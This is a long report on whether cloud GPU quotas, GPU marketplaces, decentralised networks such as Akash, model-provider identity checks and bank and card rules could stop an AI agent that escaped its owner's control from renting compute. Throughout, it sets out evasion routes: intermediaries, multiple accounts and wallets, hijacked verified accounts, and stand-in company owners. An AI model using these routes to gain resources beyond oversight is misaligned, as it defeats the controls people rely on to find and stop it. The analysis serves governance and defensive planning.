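AWS sets a separate quota for each region and each family of machines. It measures these quotas in virtual processors, which are shares of a machine's ordinary processor. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, gives a default quota of zero for machines with GPUs (the P and G families) and for machines with Amazon's own AI chips. An answer in *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*, a thread on AWS's support forum, also gives zero as the starting quota for P machines on new accounts generally.

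The default quota for ordinary machines in the European guide is five virtual processors. That is probably enough for the small server an agent needs to call a hosted model, so the quota would mainly delay agents that run their own models. AWS warns that new accounts can have quotas below the default.

Google Cloud gives new accounts a total GPU quota for all regions, in addition to a quota for each GPU model in each region. A customer who wants eight H100s in one place needs both quotas to be high enough. Google offers no standard quota for the H200 or the newer B200. Customers can get these chips under a long-term commitment or on "preemptible" machines, which Google can take back when it needs the capacity. An agent could lose a preemptible machine at any moment, even if nobody suspected it. Even customers with enough quota may find that the chips are out of stock.

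Google says quotas protect other users from unforeseen spikes in demand. Quotas also limit how large a bill a new customer can run up before paying, since clouds usually charge after use. Google and Microsoft may raise quotas automatically as a customer uses more. Google also limits how many paid projects a customer can have, and says it typically replies to requests to raise that limit in about two business days. Microsoft refuses quota increases to free-trial customers.

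### Why the quota takes longer than the identity check

AWS may approve a customer's request for a higher quota, refuse it or grant part of it. It tends to approve small increases automatically and send larger ones to staff, who may ask what the machines are for. AWS says it might be "a couple of days" before an increase takes effect. One customer complained in *It is taking ages for AWS to increase my vCPUs quota* that he had been waiting for four days.

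Written answers to such questions are weak evidence that a human is applying. In *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, on Amazon's own website for start-ups, Jamison (2026) offers a prompt for having a language model help with quota requests. Jamison says the process is complicated and causes "critical delays". If honest companies use AI to write their applications, a reviewer can't treat machine-written text as a warning sign.

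Google Cloud says that automated systems evaluate most quota requests. A reply in the forum thread *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* explains that some requests go on to human reviewers, who can consider a customer's circumstances, and that Google may ask for payment in advance. The customer who started the thread had received several automatic refusals and did not know why.

Google sometimes refuses to raise a paying customer's quota at all. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a paying customer with a quota of zero reports that the form would accept only a number "between 0 and 0". The message cited the customer's "service usage history" and suggested contacting the sales team. A user in the thread explains that Google usually looks for at least one or two monthly bills paid in full and active use of other services, but this is the user's understanding, not Google's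 stated policy. If this is right, a new customer may have to wait a month or two, much longer than any review time the companies publish.

The student's experience fits this pattern. He wanted one T4, a modest chip from 2018, and had a paid account with a verified identity. After nearly three days, Google's billing support referred him to the sales team, repeating the instruction in the original error message. His identity check had taken minutes but had no visible effect on the quota. The usual delay is probably shorter than these forum posts suggest, since customers who get their GPUs promptly have little reason to post.

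An identity check can be quick because the applicant already has the document and software can compare it with a photograph. A requirement for two months of paid bills takes longer to meet because a new customer has no billing history. An agent with convincing documents would therefore still have to wait for its account to build up that history, or persuade a reviewer to waive the requirement.

The wait is a limited defence. An agent could build up a history on several accounts at once, pay in advance, or approach the sales team. It could also take over an established account and get its quota. Quotas are most useful when an agent wants many servers, because each increase it requests gives the provider another chance to refuse and to ask why a small customer is growing so fast.

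### What providers record and what they verify

Providers hold a lot of information about their customers but have verified little of it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) surveyed this information in *Governing Through the Cloud*, using the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and conversations with providers. They also considered how easily a customer could falsify each kind of data.

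| Data | Examples | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet addresses, device identifiers | Much of it, potentially |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | With great difficulty, if at all |
| Measurements of groups of machines | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Partly, by changing how the software runs, which would probably slow it down |
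| Measurements of single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Partly, in the same way; only some providers collect these |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Cloud companies keep reliable records of machine use but not of who their customers are. A company knows exactly how long someone rented an eight-GPU server because the bill depends on it. It also collects a name and address to take payment, but once the payment goes through, it has little commercial reason to check that they are true.

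Heim and colleagues also list government identity documents among the information that providers typically collect. But a company whose privacy policy allows it to keep such documents may not ask every customer for them, and AWS doesn't ask for them at ordinary sign-up.

Even false details can help a provider link accounts if a customer reuses them. The provider could then treat those accounts as one customer when setting a quota, or close them all. Heim and colleagues note that providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, so the industry has some practice with the kind of sharing Egan and Heim wanted for compute customers.

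Finding out what a customer is running is harder. Heim and colleagues say a provider might need to disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They consider cutting off an account highly feasible, and clouds do it routinely. But a provider can't currently identify a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Providers can also sort rentals, more roughly, using measurements of the machines. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy after training on data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that the test conditions were more uniform than those in a commercial data centre and that a 5% error rate might be too high in practice. At that rate, a provider would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 rentals. Even perfect sorting would not reliably identify unsanctioned agents, because an agent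 running a language model may look much like an honest company running the same one.

### Shenzhen University's account

Reuters reported in August 2024 that China's Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The United States had banned the sale of both chips to China. The university bought the access through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, and Reuters learned of the purchase from a tender document.

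The ban did not cover cloud rental, so no check had failed, and Amazon said it complied with US law. If the intermediary opened the account, Amazon's customer records could have been accurate without containing the university's name.

The university's purchase was small. At $20,000 a month, the money would have covered an eight-GPU server for about six weeks, which is roughly what an agent might spend on a single copy. Journalists found the purchase because the university had to put it out to tender. An agent buying through an intermediary would leave no tender document.

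### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI announced document checks for organisations that use its API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models. Singh reports in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the checks were meant to reduce unsafe use. One person's document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a critical post on the company's developer forum. A user who tried an unverified account reported in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org* that OpenAI's latest reasoning models at the time required verification.

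By August 2026 OpenAI had a broader scheme. *API Organization Verification* says OpenAI may require verification of a business, an individual or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. It doesn't list the models.

An individual needs an original, physical identity document from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards. A business has to give its legal name, address and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. It may also have to supply a registration number and show that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may check these details against official business or tax records. This is much of what Egan and Heim wanted for large compute customers, although OpenAI doesn't list beneficial owners among its requirements.

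OpenAI has tightened its limit on repeat verification since 2025. Under the earlier 90-day rule, one document could verify about four organisations a year. Now each person may verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more.

Anthropic introduced its identity checks in April 2026, when TechRadar reported that users would need a passport or driving licence for "certain capabilities". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said the company was still introducing them, and only "for a few use cases". Anthropic may ask customers for identification when they use certain capabilities, during a routine check of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the use cases.

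The required documents are similar to those OpenAI asks for. An individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation does the same and also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks and stores the images.

OpenAI does not let anyone override a failed check, so a persuasive message to its staff should make no difference. Customers who fail can keep using what they already had access to. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff. Neither company publishes a usual processing time.

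Neither company says exactly what requires verification, so outsiders can't tell what share of their sales it covers. An agent that can do its work with an unrestricted model may never have to show an identity document.

### What verification can do about an agent on a hosted model

If a seller of hosted models closes an agent's account but doesn't check identity, whoever is behind the agent can come back with a new email address and payment card. OpenAI's rule of one account per person should make this harder, at least for products that require verification, because the agent would need another person's identity document and a matching face.

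The rule limits the number of verified accounts but not the number of copies, since many copies can share an account up to its spending and rate limits. If a hundred copies share one account, the seller can stop them all by closing it. The agent can protect itself by spreading them evenly over ten accounts, so that each closure stops only ten copies, but it then needs ten people's identity documents.

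An agent may also start with an account that has already passed the identity check. People who set up OpenClaw agents often give them access to their own accounts with a model seller. If such an agent escapes its owner's control, it may still be able to use the account, and the seller has no reason to ask for the identity document again. Asking for another selfie would help only if the owner refused to take it. The owner would probably notice the bill before the seller noticed anything odd, and could then cancel the agent's access.

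Third, the agent could go to another seller. Checks at OpenAI and Anthropic do not bind their competitors, some of which sell capable models for about a dollar an hour of use. The agent might have to accept a weaker model, earn less and find it harder to cover its costs. The effect of verification therefore depends on how far the models that require it outperform those that don't.

### Why these checks do not reach open-weight models

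An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented server doesn't need an account with the model's developer. After the download, the developer receives none of the agent's requests, so it can't observe misuse or close an account to stop it. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer started asking for identity documents, the check would apply only to new downloads from its own site.

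Some agents may use a hosted open-weight model to avoid renting GPUs. The company hosting it can read the agent's requests and close its account, as any other seller can. But any number of companies can offer the same model, so an agent that loses one account can look for a seller with easier terms and keep using that model.

An agent that runs its own model faces only the checks of the company that rents it the hardware. At AWS or Google, it would start with little or no GPU quota and might spend days or weeks trying to get more. In the meantime, it could apply to smaller companies, some of which may not set a quota.

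## GPU marketplaces and decentralised compute networks

Many of the smaller companies that rent out GPUs don't own them. A GPU marketplace passes most of the renter's payment to the host that owns the machine. A decentralised compute network matches hosts and renters through shared software, and no company has to approve the rental. Either way, the renter usually pays in advance, so the seller has less reason than a large cloud provider to worry about unpaid bills.

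In a market report, viabandwidth (2026) counted 588 companies selling GPU time and confirmed that 157 of them run their own hardware on their own networks. Many of the others resell or broker machines located elsewhere, so the company that takes a renter's money may be several steps away from anyone who could unplug the machine.

### From deposit to running machine

Runpod, an American company, gets its machines from two kinds of supplier. Its Community Cloud pools spare capacity from vetted hosts, while its Secure Cloud uses professional data centres, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Runpod keeps on-demand prices consistent, and Community hosts can set only a minimum bid for cheaper rentals. On some other marketplaces, each host sets its own price and decides how long the machine will be available.

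Runpod customers first buy credit with a card or cryptocurrency, according to the company's *Billing overview*, and outside companies process the payments. Those paying in cryptocurrency must complete any required KYC check before their first payment. The customer then picks a GPU and must have enough credit for one hour. Runpod's software starts the machine, deducts the cost from the balance and stops the machine when the balance reaches zero, normally without any employee reading anything about the customer.

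Runpod limits each account's spending to $80 an hour by default and raises the limit automatically as the account builds up a history. If an eight-GPU server costs $20,000 a month, or about $27 an hour, the default covers two servers but not quite three. Runpod's *3,200 Gbps Infiniband GPU Clusters* gives a similar figure. Anyone can rent up to 16 linked GPUs on demand, but customers who want up to 64 must request a higher spending limit. Customers who can't wait for the automatic increase have to write to support and describe what they are doing. AWS may ask new customers for that description before they can rent any GPUs.

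Several companies could stop a rental, but each sees only part of it. The payment processor can refuse the deposit but doesn't know which machine the money is for. The host can see how busy its machine is, but its contract may require it to keep the machine running until an agreed date. Some marketplaces also give hosts no established way to message a renter. The marketplace has the most control because it holds the renter's account. Under the terms of TensorDock, another marketplace, the renter makes an offer to the platform, which decides whether to accept it. TensorDock could therefore refuse a renter without involving the host.

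The renter may know equally little about the host. In *Vast.ai*, a review of the marketplace of that name, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting a machine in Czechia. Vast.ai had told them only the country, so they looked up the machine's internet address to guess who ran it. In *Runpod*, they report that Runpod doesn't name the underlying company either, and that one cluster they tested there came from a different provider, FarmGPU.

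If an unsanctioned agent on a rented machine attacks a website, the website's owner sees an IP address that probably belongs to the machine's host or the host's internet provider. Any complaint then has to reach the marketplace, which can match the machine to a customer's account. Meanwhile, the agent keeps running unless the host unplugs the machine.

### How a rental works on a decentralised network

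Akash Network keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the rental process, and the table adds the points where an identity check could go. Most of these checks are not existing practice.

| Step | What happens | Possible check | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The renter puts dollar-linked credit into escrow, an account that the network's software controls | Identify whoever buys the credit | The card issuer, or the exchange that sold the cryptocurrency |
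| Order | The network advertises what the renter needs for about five minutes | Require proof of identity tied to the renter's wallet | The network's software, after a vote to change its rules |
| Bid | Hosts' software offers prices, usually within two minutes | Ignore orders from unidentified wallets | Each host |
| Lease | The renter accepts a bid, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware | Require the same proof as for an order | The network's software |
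| Set-up | The renter sends the host a detailed description of the software to run | Ask for documents, or refuse certain software | The host |
| Payment | The escrow account pays the host about every six seconds | Close the lease | The host |

The software typically starts 30 to 60 seconds after the host receives the description, so the whole process can take less than five minutes. An agent that brings its own model also has to download it, which takes about 13 minutes per terabyte at ten gigabits per second and more than two hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. Even the slower download is short compared with the days or weeks a new customer can spend trying to get a GPU quota from a large cloud.

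A check at the funding step would mainly affect renters who buy credit with a card. Others get credit by destroying AKT, the network's own cryptocurrency, which involves no card issuer.

An identity rule for the whole Akash network would need a vote. *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TokenPost, summarises a report by the research firm Messari on the first quarter of 2026. It describes a change to Akash's payment system that went to a vote on 6 March, passed with 99.7% approval and took effect on 23 March. If voters wanted an identity rule, they could probably adopt one quickly once somebody had written the software.

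People who own AKT, the Akash network's token, may not want the network to require customer identification. Under the new payment system, the network buys AKT on the market and destroys it whenever a renter pays for computing. More rentals therefore mean more demand for AKT, which gives its owners a financial reason to keep unidentified renters on the network.

Hosts could screen customers without a vote. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* says that the host's software watches for new orders and decides whether to bid on them. A host could set the software to skip wallets that lack some proof of identity. The host would lose that income, though, and another could take the order, so one host's refusal would have little effect unless nearly all the others with suitable machines also refused.

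On Akash Network, the host receives the full description of the renter's software only after the two have agreed a lease. The host can still close the lease, though Akash says this is rare, and the network then refunds the renter's unspent money. An agent removed this way loses some time but can spend the refund with another host. Runpod's credit is non-refundable, so an agent that lost its Runpod account would probably lose its balance too.

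Akash helps investigators by recording its orders, bids and leases on a public ledger, so anyone can see which hosts a wallet has rented from without asking a company for its records. An update in March 2026 also lets the network record why a lease ended. Hosts could use these records to avoid a wallet with a bad history, but an agent might well switch to another, because one person can hold many wallets. Akash requires hosts that want an audit to rent from themselves with a second wallet.

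### What renters and hosts have to prove

Sellers vary widely in what they ask of customers. The table groups them by type, but individual companies within a type can be stricter or more lenient.

| Type of seller | What a renter proves | What a host proves | What leads to further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace that relies on payment | Access to an email address and a payment that goes through | Identity, at some marketplaces | A first cryptocurrency payment at some, or a request to spend more |
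| Marketplace that checks documents | Identity, with a document and a live face check | Identity, in the same way | Requests to withdraw earnings |
| Independent cloud that relies on payment | A valid payment method | Not applicable, as the company supplies the machines | Signs of fraud or abuse |
| Decentralised network | Control of a wallet with money in it | Little to register, more for an optional audit | Nothing network-wide, though a host can set conditions |

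MicroDC, a small marketplace, is among the stricter ones, requiring a government identity document and a liveness check from both renters and hosts. A small seller can therefore run such checks, but we can't tell from MicroDC's example how many customers they put off.

Vultr, an independent cloud company, tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity". This is only loosely true, because Vultr relies on whatever the payment company knows about the payer.

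Runpod checks hosts more strictly than many of its renters. Runpod's *Community Cloud host program* says that all hosts must complete KYC verification and that larger ones must also sign a provider agreement. Runpod has closed the programme to new hosts, so the programme's machines now come from people it has already checked. Checking hosts more strictly makes commercial sense because a dishonest host could steal a customer's data or take money for a machine that doesn't work, while a renter who has paid in advance can't leave an unpaid bill.

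Akash, too, puts most of its effort into checking hosts. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that a renter can choose to accept bids only from audited hosts. Akash Network has published a proposal to replace the division between audited and unaudited hosts with five levels, from "permissionless", which involves no verification, to "trusted", which requires a business registration and an outside inspection of the data centre. These levels apply only to hosts, so an unverified renter could still use a trusted host's machines.

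The proposal could nevertheless make it easier to remove an agent. Identified hosts would need a working contact address and would have to answer urgent reports, including those about security breaches, within 72 hours at the lowest identified level and one hour at the highest. Permissionless hosts would have no such duties, so someone who traced an agent to one of their machines might have nobody to contact.

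Platforms often rely on renters' promises in the terms of service instead of running checks. *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says Runpod's customers must declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or in embargoed countries. It also quotes a clause that forbids customers whose accounts Runpod has closed from opening another under their own name, "a fake or borrowed name" or a third party's name. The clause gives Runpod grounds to close the second account, but Runpod still has to notice that the same customer is behind it.

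### How many GPUs are behind these checks

Operators' figures can be much higher than the number of GPUs that someone could rent today. Akash Network claims more than 1,000 GPUs and average use of 60% in a list of milestones that includes a revenue record from February 2025. According to Messari figures reported by TokenPost, Akash had an average capacity of 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and renters were using 84 of them.

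Both counts may have been right when they were made, because the network has shrunk. TokenPost reports that GPU capacity fell by 57.5% in one quarter, which implies about 786 GPUs in the quarter before. It also gives a utilisation rate of 33.7%, but 84 GPUs in use out of 334 is 25%, and the previous quarter's figures also give 25%. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, cites a later count by the tracking site Akashstats, from around May 2026, of 217 available GPUs and 61 active hosts.

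That is very little hardware, enough for 41 servers if all 334 GPUs were in groups of eight. They probably weren't, since the network averaged 58 active hosts that quarter, or fewer than six GPUs per host. Renters paid about $253,000 over the three months, which would cover roughly four eight-GPU servers for that period at $20,000 a month each.

Most Akash rentals are small and short. The network had an average of 583 active leases, each bringing in about $145 a month. It recorded 43,540 new leases in the quarter, so the average lease lasted little more than a day. An agent copy that rented a large server for a month would stand out in these records if anyone checked them.

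Nanos and colleagues put Runpod's fleet at over 20,000 GPUs, equivalent to 2,500 eight-GPU servers. That estimate includes GPUs that customers are already using. io.net, a decentralised network, claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, about 15 times Runpod's fleet, but it is unclear how many of them a customer could rent at any moment. Render, another decentralised network, has focused on computer graphics, so its total GPU count would be a poor guide to its capacity for running language models.

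There are good reasons to doubt operators' own large GPU totals. Akash Network's proposal for checking hosts warns that a host controls the machine that reports its hardware, so it can make the machine report chips that aren't there. A host can also advertise eight real GPUs when other customers are already using four of them. The proposal treats performance tests as the final safeguard, because a machine without the advertised chips can't match their speed. Adding up different sellers' lists can also count the same machine twice, since a host and a reseller may both list it.

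Even real GPUs may be unavailable to a new customer. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. An agent would compete with companies that can sign long contracts. Such a shortage holds back agents whether or not sellers check identities, but only until supply catches up.

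An agent that uses a hosted model avoids the shortage because it needs only an ordinary small server. Akash alone had about 9,300 idle virtual processors in early 2026, enough for more than 4,600 servers with two each. Larger companies sell far more such servers.

### Which machines could run a capable model

Whether a GPU can run a model depends first on memory. The table shows how many GPUs are needed to hold the one-terabyte model described earlier, which has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and how many are needed for a version compressed to four bits each. Compression reduces the model to 250 gigabytes but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

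| GPU | Memory | GPUs needed at 16 bits | GPUs needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 24 GB | 42 | 11 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB | 32 | 8 |
| RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | 48 GB | 21 | 6 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 13 | 4 |
| H200 (data centre) | 141 GB | 8 | 2 |
| B200 (data centre) | about 180 GB | 6 | 2 |

These are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and an agent on a long task may accumulate a lot of text. In practice, a compressed model of this size would fit comfortably on one server with eight H100s.

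A home computer with one gaming card has far too little memory to run a large model. It could run a compressed model with about 30 billion parameters, which needs 15 gigabytes, but models of that size are generally worse at long tasks. Linking eleven such computers over the internet would provide enough memory, but the cards would have to exchange data for every word the model produced. The model would therefore run slowly, and it would fail whenever one owner switched off a computer.

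Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* invites individuals to rent out a single powerful machine and says the first phase is optimised for RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards. Homenode could therefore add thousands of GPUs to the network without adding any machine that could run a leading open-weight model. TokenPost's figure of 334 GPUs doesn't separate gaming cards from data-centre chips, so Akash could offer at most 41 servers to an agent running a large model.

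Other marketplaces have data-centre hardware. Runpod, for example, advertises Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026. viabandwidth found hundreds of operators listing the newer H200 and B200 chips, which shows that these are spreading beyond the large clouds. Most of the capacity that matters for agents with large models is therefore at companies with staff, bank accounts and data-centre contracts. A regulator could find these companies, and they could afford to check at least their larger customers.

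### The case for open access

Operators of decentralised networks see the lack of an approval step as a benefit. Akash Network's *The Supercloud for AI Is Live* argues that conventional providers often prioritise their largest customers, who care less about price, and presents "permissionless" access as the remedy.

However, Google's quota delayed him, not its identity check. A marketplace could ask for an identity document and still start the machine within the hour, though it would have to pay for the check and would lose some customers.

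Operators also point to price, and Akash Network claims savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's SageMaker when running AI models. This comparison overstates Akash's price advantage, because SageMaker is a managed service that does much of the customer's work. There is certainly idle hardware to rent out. *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* (2026) cites a CastAI study of data from the three largest clouds, which found that customers used only 5% of their GPU capacity on average, because AI teams request more than they need. Renting out spare machines could lower prices whether or not sellers identified the renters. For a person with one GPU, however, the cost of checking customers could use up much of the income, so the marketplace would have to do the checks.

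The privacy argument is harder to answer, because a journalist or a researcher in an authoritarian country may have good reason to hide their name from a hosting company, and any store of identity documents can leak. A marketplace could reduce the risk by having an outside company check the documents and report only whether the customer passed. The documents would still exist somewhere, and a government could demand them.

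Sellers that accept only payment cards exclude people without bank accounts, who may be able to use sellers that accept cryptocurrency instead. Those sellers could still ask for an identity document, which many people without a bank account have. People with neither would lose access, which would be hard to justify when someone wants to rent a gaming GPU for an afternoon.

Sellers could exempt rentals that small and identify only customers whose servers are large enough for a leading open-weight model. Like a lower threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme, this would miss agents that use hosted models. In March 2026 Akash launched a service that starts OpenClaw and similar agents with one click, and according to TokenPost, daily leases grew faster afterwards. Customers may have ordinary uses for these agents. If an unsanctioned agent of the same kind rented a server there, its model provider would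 be better placed than the host to notice it.

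## Banks, cards and payment processors

Banks check the identity of their card customers to prevent money laundering and fraud, but they pass almost none of this information on to compute providers that rely on the cards. An agent that only spends money may therefore face no identity check of its own. An agent that sells services also has to meet a payment company's requirements, which are much stricter for merchants than for buyers.

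### What a US bank must find out

The customer identification rule requires banks to collect a short list of details but gives them a lot of freedom in how they check them. Under the rule's text in the eCFR, an individual's address must normally be a home or business street address, though someone without one can give a relative's. Americans give a taxpayer number, which for most people is their Social Security number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or similar government document.

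A bank that opens accounts online without seeing documents needs a procedure for verifying the customer's identity, but it can choose the method. It can compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's files, ask other financial institutions for references, obtain a financial statement or contact the customer. An agent could answer an email or hold a phone conversation, but the credit bureau check would be harder to pass because an invented person has no credit history.

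The bank must also decide in advance what a customer may do with the account while verification is unfinished, so an American account can be in use before the bank has confirmed the customer's details. The bank has to keep its records of how it checked the customer for only five years after making them, so an investigator looking into a ten-year-old account might find the customer's name but no record of how the bank verified it.

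Regulators loosened one part of the rule in 2025. On 27 June, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) that banks may get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer, as credit card issuers already could. The Federal Reserve gave the banks it supervises the same exemption on 31 July, according to Orrick's *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers* (2025). Banks still need the number before they open an account, so the change does little to help an applicant with an invented name.

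### Company accounts and their owners

For a company, the bank collects a physical business address and a taxpayer number. It may then use the articles of incorporation or a business licence to verify that the company exists. Since May 2018 it has also had to identify certain people who own or run the company. *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), restates the rule, which covers each individual who owns 25% or more of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it.

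The bank must record each person who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it, so it never has to record more than five people. If five people own 20% each, it has to record only the person who runs the company. The form always requires that person, so a company with only software behind it cannot truthfully complete it.

The bank verifies these people's identities within a reasonable time after opening the account. NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, guidance from the credit union regulator, notes that a photocopy of an identity document is acceptable. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* points out a larger gap, which is that verifying who someone is does not establish that the person really owns or controls the company. The bank may accept the company's own statement of who owns it, even from a stand-in, unless the bank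 knows of facts that cast doubt on the statement.

There is also no complete federal register of company owners to check the answer against. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners to the government. A final rule revising the reporting requirement took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors.

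Until 2026, a bank generally had to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. JD Supra's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* gives the example of a business that opens a current account and a merchant account at the same bank. Under FinCEN's order of 13 February 2026, the bank can check once, and must check again only if it learns something that casts doubt on the answers or if its own risk procedures call for it. One successful check can now support several accounts. This probably weakens the safeguard only slightly, because FinCEN had already let banks accept a customer's confirmation that nothing had changed from 2018 onwards, and a stand-in would have given that confirmation.

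In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this relief permanent and to add two changes stemming from an executive order on immigration. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) explains that banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people without a Social Security number, for a beneficial owner. Banks could also ask about immigration status and work authorisation if they saw signs of fraud or a misrepresented identity. The proposal is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and would not change the customer identification rule.

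These changes would do little to slow unsanctioned AI agents. A person with a Social Security number who opened an account for an agent would easily answer the new questions, while foreign business owners would have to find other documents. Crowell & Moring also warns that banks could face discrimination claims if they question only some customers.

### How the European rules compare

The European Union has adopted a single anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on older directives. Article 19 of the regulation, *Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), requires banks to check customers when beginning a lasting relationship with them. For one-off business, the general threshold is €10,000, but banks and most other financial companies must check anyone who transfers €1,000 or more. Transactions with a similar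 origin, destination and purpose count together, so splitting a payment does not in itself avoid the threshold.

Article 19 also requires a bank to run a check when it doubts that it is dealing with the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. A European bank that suspected software had taken over an account would therefore have to investigate. The American identification rule applies when an account is opened, so US banks would have to catch a later takeover through their separate duty to monitor for suspicious transactions.

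European banks must generally finish verifying a customer before the account can make payments. EU countries also keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, and banks must report when a customer's information doesn't match a register. A stand-in listed as the owner still passes this check. AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), a February draft from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would specify what information banks must collect.

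### One card payment, from the bank to the GPU seller

Suppose a customer buys $660 of credit from a GPU marketplace, enough for about a day on an eight-GPU server that rents for $20,000 a month. The payment passes through several companies, and only the first has identified anyone.

| Step | Company | What it knows about the payer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank issues the card, perhaps years earlier | Issuer (the cardholder's bank) | Name, address, date of birth and identification number |
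| The customer types in the card details | Payment processor, which often runs the form | The card number, and whatever name and postcode the customer typed |
| The request travels to the issuer | Acquirer (the company that accepts card payments for the merchant), then the card network | The card number, the amount and the merchant |
| The issuer approves the payment | Issuer | Who holds the account, but not who is at the keyboard |
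| The marketplace adds the credit | Marketplace | That the payment went through, and a few facts about the card |
| The machine starts | Host | Usually nothing |

The request and the answer take a few seconds. The seller typically sees the card's last four digits, its country of issue and whether it is credit, debit or prepaid. It may also learn whether the security code and postcode matched the issuer's records. The issuer does not send back the cardholder's name. The seller may have a name that the customer typed, but in an ordinary payment nobody compares it with the bank's records. The card networks have begun to offer name matching, which sellers can ignore.

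In Europe, the cardholder must also approve most online payments, often in the bank's app. This ties the payment to someone with access to the cardholder's phone. No other step in the sequence comes as close to an identity check at purchase, but later charges to a stored card usually go through without this approval. US law has no equivalent requirement.

### Where reliance on the card fails

The eCFR allows a bank to rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution has a federal regulator and an anti-money-laundering programme, and signs a contract requiring it to certify each year that it carries out the checks. The EU regulation similarly makes use of other banks' standards: one of the extra precautions it lists for high-risk customers is to require the first payment to come from an account in the customer's own name at a bank with equally strict standards.

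A compute provider that asks only for a card has no such contract with the card's issuer. When the issuer approves a charge, the provider learns mainly that it is likely to be paid.

A card fails as an identity check when someone other than the cardholder uses it, such as an employee, a relative or an agent that has escaped its owner's control. The bank's records remain correct, but they identify the cardholder rather than the user. The same is true of a stolen card, except that the real cardholder is likely to dispute the charge.

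Card numbers are also an unreliable way to count customers. Some banks and card companies let one account holder create many virtual card numbers, for legitimate reasons such as limiting the damage if a shop leaks one. A provider that allows one account per card could therefore mistake one person with ten numbers for ten customers. The issuer could see that the numbers belong to the same person, but it has no reason to check on the provider's behalf.

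To a bank, a $660 payment to a hosting company looks like ordinary business spending. The card issuer might block it if the amount is unusual for the cardholder, but it can't see that the server it pays for will run a copy of an agent.

The card is more useful after something has gone wrong. Investigators can trace it from the marketplace through the processor to the issuer, using legal orders where needed, and obtain the name the marketplace never had. This can take a while if the companies are in different countries, and the agent may have moved by then.

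### Receiving money

Payment companies check merchants more closely than buyers because a merchant can cost them money. If a merchant collects $50,000 for work it never delivers and then disappears, the customers dispute the charges and the acquirer or processor may have to refund them. Runpod has a similar reason for checking the hosts on its marketplace more strictly than it checks many renters.

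Stripe, one of the largest processors, asks a new American merchant for its legal name, address, taxpayer number and a website or description of what it sells. The merchant also provides a bank account for its earnings and names a representative, who gives a date of birth, home address and at least part of a Social Security number. Companies must also name their larger owners. Stripe can ask for identity documents if the details don't match its records, and it can withhold a merchant's earnings until it is satisfied.

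The law also focuses on the merchant. Article 19 of the EU regulation requires a payment company to treat the merchant as its customer when it starts a shopper's bank transfer from the merchant's website. A US bank that opens a merchant account for a company has to know the company's beneficial owners, although it can now rely on an earlier check. US processors also need merchants' taxpayer numbers because they generally have to report merchants' receipts to the tax authority.

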